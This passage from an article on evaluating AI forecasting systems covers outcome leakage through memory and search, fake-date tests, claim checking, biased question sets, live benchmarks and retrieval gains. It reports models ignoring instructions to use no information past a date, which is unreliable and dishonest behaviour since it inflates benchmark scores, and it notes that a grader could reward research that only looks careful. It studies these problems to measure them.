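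One of the paper's examples also shows how hard it is to establish that a model has no memory of an outcome. The paper treats a question about an Israel–Lebanon ceasefire by 1 January 2025 as unknown to Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose stated cutoff is January 2025. The ceasefire began on 27 November 2024. Gemini cited a report from 25 November, despite the instruction to use nothing after 2022, and gave a probability of only 0.45. It was still drawing on its memory of 2024, but that memory was incomplete.

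Even a gap of zero would not show that an instruction had restored a model's earlier state of knowledge, because the model could be answering badly. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked older models to predict share prices a year ahead, choosing cases where the models could recall the true price. GPT-4o came within 3% of the true price 87% of the time when given only a pretend date, and 7% of the time when also told to use no later information. The added instruction stopped it from repeating the answer but did not lead it to make sensible forecasts, as the average distance between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from about $72 to $491.

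Liu and colleagues also asked the models for the exact dates of about 300 events that nobody could have predicted. With the instruction, GPT-4o still gave the correct date 38% of the time when the pretended date was a week before the event, but only 3.5% of the time when it was a year before. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rates were 98% and 72%. The questions already revealed that the event would happen, so they test whether models follow the instruction more than how well they forecast. But the results suggest that the instruction is least effective over the short horizons common in backtests.

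### The same economy in 2030

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, test for memory without a second set of questions. They give a model the current US interest rate, economic growth and inflation, and ask for a forecast one year ahead. They tell it to use no other knowledge from the three years before the forecast date or from any later time. They then repeat the request with the same figures and the same limit on knowledge, but say the date is February 2030.

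A model that obeyed the limit should give the same range of forecasts both times. If $F_{\text{real}}(x)$ and $F_{\text{fake}}(x)$ are the shares of forecasts at or below $x$, the test measures the largest difference between them:

$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{real}}(x)-F_{\text{fake}}(x)\right|$$

Eliseev and Seleznev did this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each real date and 100 for its fake counterpart. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed on all three statistics, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. The differences were largest around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

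For November 2008, the figures were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. The models usually read these as the start of a recession when given the real date, but focused more on inflation when the same figures were dated 2030. DeepSeek's explanations for 2008 often mentioned no real events and would have looked reasonable without the 2030 forecasts for comparison.

Failing this test doesn't prove that a model used the outcome. Most of the forbidden facts that Eliseev and Seleznev found in the explanations came from the three years before the forecast date, which an ordinary backtest would allow. The models also failed a second version of the test, which permits everything up to the forecast date. But a model legitimately knows more about 2008 than about 2030, so we should expect some difference. The clearest evidence of a leak is a single inflation forecast dated August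 2008, in which Qwen3 referred to the collapse in oil prices late that year.

The models could also react to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by varying the fake date up to 2035. The forecasts changed somewhat, but usually much less than they did between the real and fake dates.

Memory can also make a forecast worse. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled US unemployment and recent inflation closely, but blended first estimates of GDP growth with later revisions even when asked for only one of them. On a question that depends on the first estimate, like the one about UK growth, remembering a revised figure could lead the model to the wrong answer. Researchers therefore can't correct for memory by subtracting a fixed amount from a score.

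### Checking for remembered outcomes

The simplest check is to run the model without search and compare it with a constant forecast. If a share $b$ of the questions resolved yes, always answering $b$ gives a Brier score of $b(1-b)$. For FABench, where 62% resolved yes, that is 0.236. A much lower score without search would be a reason to suspect that the model remembers outcomes. The forecasting experiment by El Lahib and colleagues passes this check, since gpt-oss-120b barely beat a constant forecast of 0.5 when it had no pages to read.

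A model can also beat a constant honestly. Knowing that quarterly UK growth rarely exceeds 0.6% is enough to do so on the GDP question. It therefore helps to see whether the advantage disappears at the training cutoff. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, plot each model's accuracy without search against the date on which questions opened. They also remove every question that opened before the model's stated cutoff and compare the scores, starting from the same 120 questions:

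| Model | Stated cutoff | Questions removed | Correct, all questions | Correct, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 65 | 69.2% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2025 | 52 | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | May 2025 | 52 | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 12 | 67.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 2 | 53.3% | 53.4% |

These figures imply that GPT-5.4 answered about 83% of the removed questions correctly. Memory is the most likely explanation for much of the 30-point difference. But the model can't have remembered all the outcomes, because some of the removed questions resolved after its cutoff. Older questions may also have been easier.

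Gemini's steady score is harder to interpret. Gemini could be better at forecasting from general knowledge, or its stated cutoff could be too early, in which case the filter left in questions whose outcomes were in its training data. The plot could help separate these explanations, but Chi and colleagues warn that it uses too few questions for precise monthly estimates. They could not apply the filter to Qwen3.5 because it has no published cutoff.

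### Checking every claim

TimeSPEC, the claim-checking system from *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* mentioned earlier, is an attempt to make old questions usable. It works in five steps:

1. The model searches with a date limit and writes a draft forecast with its reasons.
2. A checker splits the reasons into single claims and sorts them into nine types. Definitions and stable facts pass. Statements of the outcome or its consequences fail. Other claims need a date, which the checker looks up on the web if it seems doubtful.
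3. If any claim fails, the model runs different searches and writes a new draft.
4. The checker examines the new draft.
5. The model makes a final forecast from the question and the claims that passed.

The paper also measures how much of a forecast's reasoning rests on later information. It gives each claim a weight $\phi_i$, called a Shapley value, which is the claim's average effect on the prediction score over every order in which the claims could be added. Suppose the score is 0 with no claims, 0.2 with claim A, 0.1 with claim B and 0.4 with both. A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its weight is 0.25. B's weight is 0.15. With $\ell_i=1$ for a claim that became public after the forecast date and 0 otherwise, the leaked share is

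$$\frac{\sum_i|\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}$$

If only A leaked, the share would be 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%.

One real question was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with a forecast date of 1 September 2018. Three of the model's seven claims described a settlement with the US financial regulator. The model dated the settlement to late August, and the checker corrected this to 29 September. A fourth claim gave the size of the fine. The leaked share was 46%. The checker also classed three dated events, including the tweet, as timeless definitions, so it didn't check their dates. All three happened before the forecast date, but a later event misclassified in this way would also pass the check.

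The main experiment switches search and checking on and off for three models. It uses 1,942 old questions, which the models might remember, and 827 questions that resolved after their training cutoffs. Each cell gives the figures for Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in that order:

| Setup | Leaked share, old questions (%) | Brier score, old questions | Leaked share, new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
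| Date instruction only | 5.2 / 2.7 / 1.0 | 0.195 / 0.132 / 0.161 | 0.6 / 0.5 / 0.2 |
| Checking, no search | 1.6 / 1.7 / 0.8 | 0.201 / 0.132 / 0.160 | 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.2 |
| Search, no checking | 13.1 / 8.9 / 4.7 | 0.146 / 0.122 / 0.158 | 16.7 / 17.0 / 18.5 |
| Both (TimeSPEC) | 1.8 / 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.161 / 0.126 / 0.161 | 3.7 / 2.7 / 4.2 |

The models can't have memorized the outcomes of the new questions, so nearly all the leaks in the third row must come from search. Checking removed most of them. The paper concludes that search and checking are both necessary, but that conclusion depends heavily on Qwen's results. For Claude, TimeSPEC was no more accurate than the date instruction alone.

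The low leaked shares on old questions may understate leakage, because the measure covers only what a model writes down. Li and colleagues found that memory can improve a forecast without appearing in the reasoning. A model that has memorized the outcome may also give nearly the same forecast whichever claims it is given, so a leaked claim would get little weight.

The final step has the same weakness. The model still has its memory during this step, which the paper describes as a closed world, and it is only instructed to use nothing except the approved claims. The paper acknowledges that TimeSPEC blocks remembered facts without removing them, but "blocks" overstates its effect on facts that influence a forecast without being stated.

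In a test on share prices, Qwen had to rank groups of five shares by their returns over the six months from December 2019, just before the pandemic. On a scale where random ranking scores 0.5, it scored 0.704 with the date instruction and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. The drop suggests that memory had inflated the first score. Some of the remaining advantage over random ranking could also come from memory, so the paper goes too far in presenting the second score as what an honest analyst could have achieved at the time.

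Models trained only on text from before a given date would avoid the problem, but Eliseev and Seleznev note that existing ones are several orders of magnitude smaller than current models.

### Questions that answer themselves

A model with no memory of an outcome can sometimes deduce it from the fact that the question is in the test. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 and that every question in it has resolved can conclude that the answer is no.

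The same applies to any question about whether something will happen before a deadline, if the test takes place before that deadline. Suppose 100 such questions have deadlines a year away, and 30 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. After six months, about 15 questions have resolved, all of them yes. The other 85 are still open, so a researcher who collects only resolved questions gets a set in which yes is always correct.

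Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions used by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In PROPHET, a benchmark from 2025, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a forecaster who knew when they had resolved.

The remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been known by the time of the test. For most questions, this means waiting until the deadline has passed, even if the event has already happened. The SpaceX question resolved yes in March 2024, but a backtest should not have included it before June, when it could also have resolved no.

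### Questions written from later news

Researchers who need thousands of questions often have a language model write them from news articles published after the forecast date. News mostly reports things that happened. For example, an article about schools closing in Nevada can lead to a question, but nobody writes an article about schools staying open in Washington.

The questions can also contain details that nobody would have asked about beforehand. One question in a dataset by Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would put the chance near zero, unless they recognized that the question came from a news report, in which case they would say yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific in this way, though they admit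 that the judgment is subjective.

They also measured how much the wording gives away. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on part of each dataset and tested it on later questions, without any documents:

| Questions | Correct | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, yes or no | Over 80% | 50% |
| Dai and colleagues, four options | Up to 80% | 25% |
| Four options, rewritten with a newer model and better prompts | 55% | 25% |
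| Metaculus | 55% | 50% |
| Manifold | 59% | 50% |

Such a weak model is very unlikely to have forecast the events, so it must have picked up patterns in the wording. This doesn't prove that larger models use the same patterns, and Paleka and colleagues don't claim it does. However, training a model on such questions would strongly reward it for learning these patterns.

A test built from later articles also contains too few failures. If a company closes early in 2025, few of those articles will lead to a question about its third-quarter revenue, although a forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked one.

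Adding altered versions of the questions that have the opposite answer helps partly, because it balances yes and no answers, but the questions still contain too much detail. Questions with a name as the answer, as in OpenForesight, avoid the bias towards yes, but they still tend to concern appointments and awards that actually happened. It is safer to write questions from what was public on the forecast date, or to generate them by a fixed rule from a schedule. The UK GDP question meets both criteria, and ONS would publish a number whichever way it resolved.

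## Testing on questions whose outcomes are still unknown

Asking about an event that has not happened yet avoids most of these problems, because there is no outcome to leak and nobody can word the question to fit it. The forecaster can search the live web without a date filter or a screening model, as it would in real use. The only problem that can remain is the bias from early resolutions, which occurs if researchers score a round before all its deadlines have passed.

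### What open questions cost

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark ForecastBench. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), a system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after submission. A preliminary ranking, which uses only questions about data series, usually appears after about 10 days, once at least 225 of those questions have resolved.

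Live samples are also small. Metaculus's professional forecasters answered only 99 of the 297 scored questions in the spring 2026 round of FutureEval, its series of bot tournaments. Nobody can repeat a live round, so technical faults count against a bot as much as bad judgment does. One of the ten bots chosen to face the professionals answered 71 of those 99 questions.

Results also vary between rounds, because each has new questions. FutureX, which has weekly rounds, ranked the planned team of agents built by Chai and colleagues fourth, second, first and sixth in four consecutive weeks. Its overall leaderboard covers eight weeks and uses a Bradley–Terry model, which in its standard form gives each system $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ such that

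$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

The model can compare two systems that never competed in the same week, as long as both faced some of the same opponents. It removes the effect of a difficult week but not the luck in each result.

### What each benchmark lets a forecaster see

ForecastBench allows any tools, added context or extra training, and forecasters can use current market prices. FutureX also lets agents search the live web with their own tools.

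Prophet Arena, another live benchmark with questions from prediction markets, fixes the news sources models can use. Alur and colleagues object that this makes the task much easier, because they consider search the most important part of forecasting. But fixed sources help in comparing models, because if two models read the same articles, a difference between their forecasts can't come from one having found better evidence.

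FutureEval lets bots do their own research but limits their time. In the spring round, Metaculus released a question every two hours, day and night, and closed each one after 90 minutes. It hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, but some FutureEval questions also run on the main Metaculus site, where a bot might find a public crowd forecast.

The professionals had three days to answer each question, and the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of that period. The bots could therefore read almost three days more news than a professional who answered on the first day and never returned. But the professionals could revise their forecasts, see each other's and discuss them.

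### How a late forecast brings leaks back

Testing on an open question keeps the outcome out of the model's evidence only if the forecast is made before anyone could learn the outcome. The official resolution date is a poor substitute for that time because it often comes later.

Suppose a tournament accepts forecasts on the UK GDP question until an administrator resolves it on 14 August. ONS published the answer on 13 August, so a bot searching that evening could copy it. The test would then leak the answer in the same way as a backtest that uses an unfiltered search engine.

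A late forecast can also have an unfair advantage before the outcome is public. A bot that forecast on 17 July could read the ONS release showing that growth in May was only 0.1%, which a bot on 1 July could not. If the later bot gave a probability of 0.03 and the earlier one 0.1, their squared errors would be 0.0009 and 0.01. The later bot would score better because of the release, even if both were equally skilled. A short submission window like FutureEval's prevents most of this.

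Tao and colleagues found in their live searches that some questions are already settled in practice when a forecaster first sees them. Organizers need to remove these questions because a forecaster can answer them just by searching.

Questions also stop being live once their outcomes are known. Running a new model on last month's FutureX questions, for example, is a backtest and needs the same safeguards as any other.

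### Bots against professionals in 2026

FutureEval compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten professionals on the same questions. In spring, Metaculus chose the bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the bots give the actual outcome probability $p_b$ and the professionals give it $p_h$, the bots score

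$$100\ln\frac{p_b}{p_h}$$

A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won the latest round by 0.26 points per question.

| Round | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
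| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20.03 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

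The further improvement in summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784). The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur in more than nine rounds out of ten. The summer interval in the table, which is calculated from that p-value, is much wider than the spring one, so the summer round is weaker evidence that the teams are equally good, even though its gap is smaller.

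If results vary as much as they did in the spring round, estimating the gap to within one point in either direction would take nearly 1,300 shared questions, or about 13 rounds of the same size. Because the score is logarithmic, a single mistake can also change the average a lot. If the bots give 0.01 to something that happens and the professionals give it 0.10, the bots lose 230 points. Over 99 questions, this one forecast lowers their average by 2.3 points, nine times the summer gap.

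The result applies to a carefully selected team. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Among individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten in summer, compared with nine of the top ten in spring.

### How the leading bots do their research

GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, runs several kinds of research in parallel, according to its maker. It gets news from AskNews, gets longer research reports from AskNews and Perplexity, and searches with GPT-5. Another component takes screenshots of the pages linked in the resolution rule and has a model read them.

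The screenshots may help with a common weakness of forecasting agents. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), agents can't always read pages that people can, especially pages that depend on JavaScript. But a backtest usually has to block the page that settles a question, so it could miss much of the screenshots' benefit.

De Neufville works with Preseen, a company whose bots came second and fifth in the spring tournament. For one question, its agent read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. These examples show what an agent can find in primary sources, but not how much such searches improve its average score.

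Metaculus's *FutureEval* reports that winning bots averaged about 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.00 for the others, and that agentic search tends to do better than a single round of retrieval. The best bots also used newer models. Nine of the ten highest-scoring bots in a survey of outside makers used GPT-5.4. Metaculus's own best bot, which used GPT-5.1 and only AskNews for research, came 18th out of 173. Better research probably explains part of that difference, but the tournament results aren't enough to separate its effect from that of a better model.

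### Parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that several systems on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Tests of equal accuracy gave one-sided p-values of 0.41 for the top system (from the company Cassi AI), 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind system. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove that these systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

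Cassi's system breaks each question into sub-questions, writes search queries, and filters the results by relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and gives the final probability. The company has recently improved how the system gathers and organizes information, but the institute doesn't report how much these changes helped.

The comparison's main weakness is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions. It warns that these estimates become less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. FutureEval's comparison is much smaller but more direct, because people and bots answer the same questions over the same days.

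Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity finding. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It argues that answering some of the market questions is mostly a matter of looking up data, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. It also objects that nobody has checked whether the top systems forecast independently or mainly reuse market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated with those prices at 0.994. This is a serious objection to treating the market results as evidence of good research, since a system could score well on these questions without finding anything new.

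### Whether backtests predict live results

Chai and colleagues tested whether scores from their Time Machine, which filters live search results for backtests, agree with live FutureX scores. They compared offline results on 61 old questions with live results from one week in May 2026. The correlation was 0.92, and they conclude that the offline test is a reliable substitute for the live one.

That conclusion is too strong. The 11 points in the comparison come from only five methods. The planned team, a single GPT-5.4 agent and a single Kimi K2.5 agent each contribute three runs, and two GPT-5.4 voting ensembles contribute one each. All runs of a method share the same live score, so repeated runs add little independent evidence. With five independent points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.92 would run from about 0.2 to almost 1. Four of the five methods also use GPT-5.4,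 so the comparison provides little evidence on whether a backtest would rank different models correctly.

A high correlation would not rule out leaks either, because the correlation would stay the same if leaks added ten points to every method's offline score. A high correlation can support using a backtest to choose between designs, but not treating the score as an estimate of live accuracy.

Live tests can rank the same systems differently. In September 2026, Chai and colleagues tested several systems on live questions as part of their work on agents that fold their notes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the second-best Brier score (0.153) on 126 Polymarket questions but the worst (0.199) of the seven systems tested on 229 ForecastBench questions. Kimi-K2.6 led on FutureX but not on the other two benchmarks. A backtest that matches one live benchmark may therefore not match another.

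Alur and colleagues used MarketNightly, a live test limited to actively traded prediction markets. They compared each forecast with the market price on the same question, which removes much of the effect of an easy or difficult question set. The AIA Forecaster did slightly worse than the market in their backtest of 1,610 market questions. It was highly competitive with the market in the live test, though they call the sample modest.

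The system's forecasts did not become much worse on live questions, where leaks were impossible, so it is less likely that large leaks explain its backtest performance. The live result can't rule out small leaks. Suppose the difference in squared error between the system and the market has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. Detecting an average difference of 0.004, roughly the possible leak effect estimated earlier for the AIA Forecaster, would then take about 2,400 questions.

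### Training on open questions

FutureWorld trains agents on unresolved questions. The agents search the live web, make forecasts, and receive rewards only after the outcomes are known. This prevents them from learning to copy leaked answers.

The delay before outcomes are known is a serious obstacle to training. The developer must either almost stop training until the reward arrives or keep training and apply the reward to the behavior of an older version of the model.

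Outcomes are also a noisy measure of research quality. Chai and colleagues examined 150 runs on 30 live Polymarket questions and found that runs with errors in their research or reasoning picked the correct outcome about as often as runs without them. A reward based only on the outcome would therefore reinforce some bad research and punish some good research.

Their alternative is to have another model, GLM-5.2, grade each stage of the research without knowing the outcome. It grades five things: the searches, the treatment of evidence, the reasoning, the probabilities and the notes. Each has three criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points. With $x_{d,j}$ as the points for criterion $j$ in area $d$, the reward is

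$$r=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{5}\displaystyle\sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{x_{d,1}+x_{d,2}+x_{d,3}}{6} & \text{if there is no serious violation}\\[2ex] -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Serious violations include invented facts and leaked outcomes. Training with these rewards lowered a small model's Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on the live ForecastBench questions and from 0.162 to 0.147 on the Polymarket questions. A second training method with the same rewards reached only 0.176 and 0.160, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The grader could also reward research that merely looks careful, which can be checked only with resolved questions.

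## How much retrieval improves accuracy

The simplest way to measure how much retrieval improves forecasts is to run the same model on the same questions with and without search. The first large test of this kind, in 2024, found no benefit. Most later tests have found a benefit, but its size varies a lot.

### No gain in 2024

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave models news articles through the fixed pipeline of Halawi and colleagues. On 1,000 questions, half of which asked about combinations of two events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.123 without the news and 0.143 with it (lower is better). GPT-4o went from 0.128 to 0.137 and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.134 to 0.139. On the 200 single-event questions that people also answered, Claude got slightly worse with news and GPT-4o slightly better.

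*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) compared models with and without internet access and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. The tournament had only 31 questions, and the paper concludes that it can't provide evidence for or against an effect.

So the case against search rested mainly on one pipeline, which wrote all its queries before reading anything. Alur and colleagues tested whether better searching would change the result. They anonymized two search services and used each in two ways on 498 ForecastBench questions:

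| Search | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1230 |
| Weaker service, three fixed queries | 0.1217 |
| Weaker service, agentic search | 0.1182 |
| Better service, three fixed queries | 0.1174 |
| Better service, agentic search | 0.1140 |

The weaker service with fixed queries barely improved the score, much as in 2024. Letting the model choose its own queries improved the score by about 0.003 with either service, and switching to the better service improved it by about 0.004. Alur and colleagues suggest the better service did well because it returned direct answers to the model's questions, while the other returned whole web pages with little relevant text.

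The full gain of 0.009 may overstate how much search helps. The best score in the table, 0.1140, matches the score Alur and colleagues report for the average of ten runs, while a single run scored 0.1182. If the score without search came from a single run, averaging would explain nearly half of the gain. Undetected leaks could explain a similar amount, based on the earlier estimate of about 0.004 for this system. Neither problem would explain why agentic search beat fixed queries with both services, unless agentic search also leaked more.

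### Market prices as evidence

Alur and colleagues have a second explanation for the results of 2024. The best models on ForecastBench saw the current market price, which already sums up much of the news. A model with the price therefore has less to gain from searching. They tested this on the 76 questions that came from prediction markets:

| | Without the market price | With the market price |
|---|---|---|
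| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Agentic search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. Giving the price to a model without search closed 42% of the gap between no search and agentic search. Alur and colleagues take this as evidence that prices strongly reduce the effect of search.

In the paper's table, search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it, about 27% in both cases. The price was useful but hardly replaced search, so the weak search pipeline is the better explanation for the missing gain.

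A price in the prompt makes it harder to judge how good a system's research is. The highest-ranked model on ForecastBench in 2024 scored 0.107 on these 76 questions, so it would have done better by repeating the price it was given. Here too, the model with the price but no search did worse than the price, and only the versions with search did better.

The scoring rule may also have hidden some benefit from news. Until a market question resolves, Karger and colleagues score each forecast against the platform's latest crowd forecast. A model that repeats today's crowd forecast will usually be close to next month's. If a model departs from the crowd forecast because of an article, it loses points until the question resolves or the crowd moves too, even if the article was right.

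Alur and colleagues' table covers only 76 questions, and its best score, 0.075, matches that of the complete AIA Forecaster, which includes a supervisor and a statistical correction. If the rows without search lacked these steps, search improved accuracy by less than the table suggests.

The other 422 questions were about data series. If the gain on market questions was really about 0.03, the overall gain of 0.009 implies a gain of only about 0.005 on data series. This is plausible, because most of what can be known about next month's temperature can be inferred from past values. A benchmark with many such questions will show a small benefit from search, however good the search is.

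In real use, there is no reason to withhold the market price from a forecasting system, but its developers must decide how much weight to give it. On 1,610 questions from actively traded markets, Alur and colleagues found that forecasts combining their system's output with the price were more accurate than the price alone, although the system alone was less accurate than the price. This suggests that the system's research found information traders had missed. Leaked information from after the forecast date would have the same effect, though, so results from live forecasting would be more convincing.

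Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, provide some evidence on when to trust the market price. They tested ten models on 150 markets from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, without showing them the prices. Claude Opus 4.5 with search sometimes differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points. When the price was between 40% and 60%, Claude's forecast was closer to the outcome in 81% of 68 such cases. When the price was above 90% or below 10%, Claude was closer in only 20% of 81 cases. A forecaster should therefore be slow to abandon an extreme price. The 81% is harder to trust, because only a date filter kept later information out of the searches, and several of these cases can come from the same market.

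### Eight models with and without evidence

For FABench, Wang and colleagues asked eight recent models the same 287 questions in four settings and blocked market prices in every setting. The table shows gains in Brier Index points over the score without retrieval.

| Model | Score without retrieval | Gain, archive | Gain, screened web | Gain, both | Pages opened per question, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
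| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | +5.0 | +6.4 | +5.8 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | +3.5 | +4.7 | +4.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | +3.2 | +4.0 | +4.1 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | +3.0 | +4.1 | +4.1 | 3.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | +2.6 | +3.2 | +3.0 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | +1.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | +2.5 | +2.8 | +2.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +1.5 | 0.6 |

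Every model improved in every retrieval setting. With both sources, the average gain was 3.4 points, or roughly 0.03 on the Brier score. That is close to the gain Alur and colleagues found on market questions and more than three times their gain on ForecastBench as a whole.

The archive column matters most, because the archive can't contain pages from after the forecast date. The archive alone gave about four fifths of the average gain from both sources, so leaked web pages can't be the main reason that retrieval helped. Without retrieval, the best model scored only 5 points more than a constant forecast of 0.5, so the models don't seem to have memorized the outcomes either.

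In one example, retrieval improved every model's forecast of whether the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.50% on 16 July. Without tools, the models extrapolated from a long run of unchanged rates and gave probabilities between 0.60 and 0.83 for no change. With retrieval, they found that the bank's committee had split at its last vote, that its governor had given new guidance, and that inflation was rising. Every model then lowered its probability to 0.30 or less, and the bank raised the rate.

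Having two sources was no better than having one. Wang and colleagues compared the two-source forecast with the two single-source forecasts on the 233 questions that every model answered in all four settings. The two-source forecast was the best of the three in 32% of cases, in the middle in 36% and the worst in 32%, which is roughly what a third run with the same evidence would give. For six of the eight models, averaging the two single-source forecasts did at least as well as letting the agent use both sources, although averaging needs two runs.

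Wang and colleagues argue that a model's rank depends less on what it already knows than on how much it researches. The number of pages a model opened had a rank correlation of 0.83 with its gain, while its score without retrieval had a correlation of 0.24. But with only eight models, the 95% interval for the 0.83 correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.97. The models also differ in many other ways, and a model that is good at using evidence may also open more pages.

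Results for individual models suggest that the first few searches produce most of the gain in accuracy. GPT-6 Astra gained 3.2 points with an average of three tool calls per question in the archive, and 4.1 points with ten calls when it had both sources. In TimeSeek, Claude Opus 4.5 did best relative to the market with four to seven searches and worse with 13 or more. The extra searches may not have caused the worse results, because a model may search longer when a question is hard. Testing this would require giving the same model different search limits on the same questions.

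Retrieval also brought most of the models close to the market's accuracy. On 54 questions linked to Polymarket, all eight models scored 1.8 to 10.8 points below the market price without retrieval. With both sources, six of them scored between 1.8 points below the price and 2.7 above it. But many of these markets were small, and a price is easier to match when few people have bet. Half of the 33 markets that Wang and colleagues took directly from Polymarket had less than about $10,400 in total trading. In the live test by Tao and colleagues, no model beat the market's last price.

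### A run in which the archive did not help

An earlier FABench run, with a forecast date of 1 March 2026, gave much weaker results. On 232 questions written by agents, two of the three models did worse with the archive than without retrieval:

| Model | Without retrieval | Archive | Screened web |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.1 | 52.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 51.3 | 51.8 | 53.0 |
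| Qwen3.6-Flash | 49.2 | 48.8 | 49.7 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was in both runs, lost 1.5 points with the archive in March and gained 3.5 in July.

Wang and colleagues used an earlier version of the environment for the March run and allowed at most 20 tool calls per question, compared with 100 in July. In July, DeepSeek averaged 18 calls per question with the archive and 33 with both sources, so a limit of 20 would have cut off many of its searches. The March questions also covered events further ahead, up to 306 days compared with 184 in July, and news from the forecast date is less useful for an event ten months later.

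The 1.5-point loss in March could also be due to chance. In July, Wang and colleagues compared DeepSeek's scores on 233 questions when it used the archive and when it used the screened web, and the 95% interval for the difference extended nearly two points either way.

Results from a separate set of 300 Polymarket questions from March, with a limit of 50 calls, fit the July results better. All three models improved with the archive, by 0.5 to 2.3 points. The March run makes it risky to assume that every combination of archive and agent will gain three or four points, though it doesn't overturn the July result.

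### Questions chosen because the archive can answer them

Hindcast appears to give stronger support for retrieval. Ye and colleagues tested nine open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 216 Polymarket questions and averaged five runs of each. Searching the Reddit archive improved the Brier score of eight models. The best result came from Qwen3-32B, whose score improved from 0.234 to 0.179. The ninth model, a small one trained to write long chains of reasoning, worsened from 0.256 to 0.318.

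The problem is how Ye and colleagues chose the questions. They started with 3,427 resolved yes-or-no markets and searched the archive for evidence on each side, up to the day the market closed. A language model that knew the outcome labeled each search result. For each side, the program then calculated

$$s = 2n_{\text{strong}} + n_{\text{weak}} - n_{\text{contra}}$$

where the three counts are the results with strong evidence for that side, weak evidence for it, and evidence against it. The model compared the two sides and judged how well the archive supported the actual outcome. Only markets with strong support stayed in the pool from which the 216 came.

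Ye and colleagues adopted this rule because a search agent's ability can't be measured if the archive contains nothing relevant. But the rule also removes markets where the evidence was plentiful but wrong, and where retrieval therefore reduces accuracy. Wang and colleagues make a similar objection.

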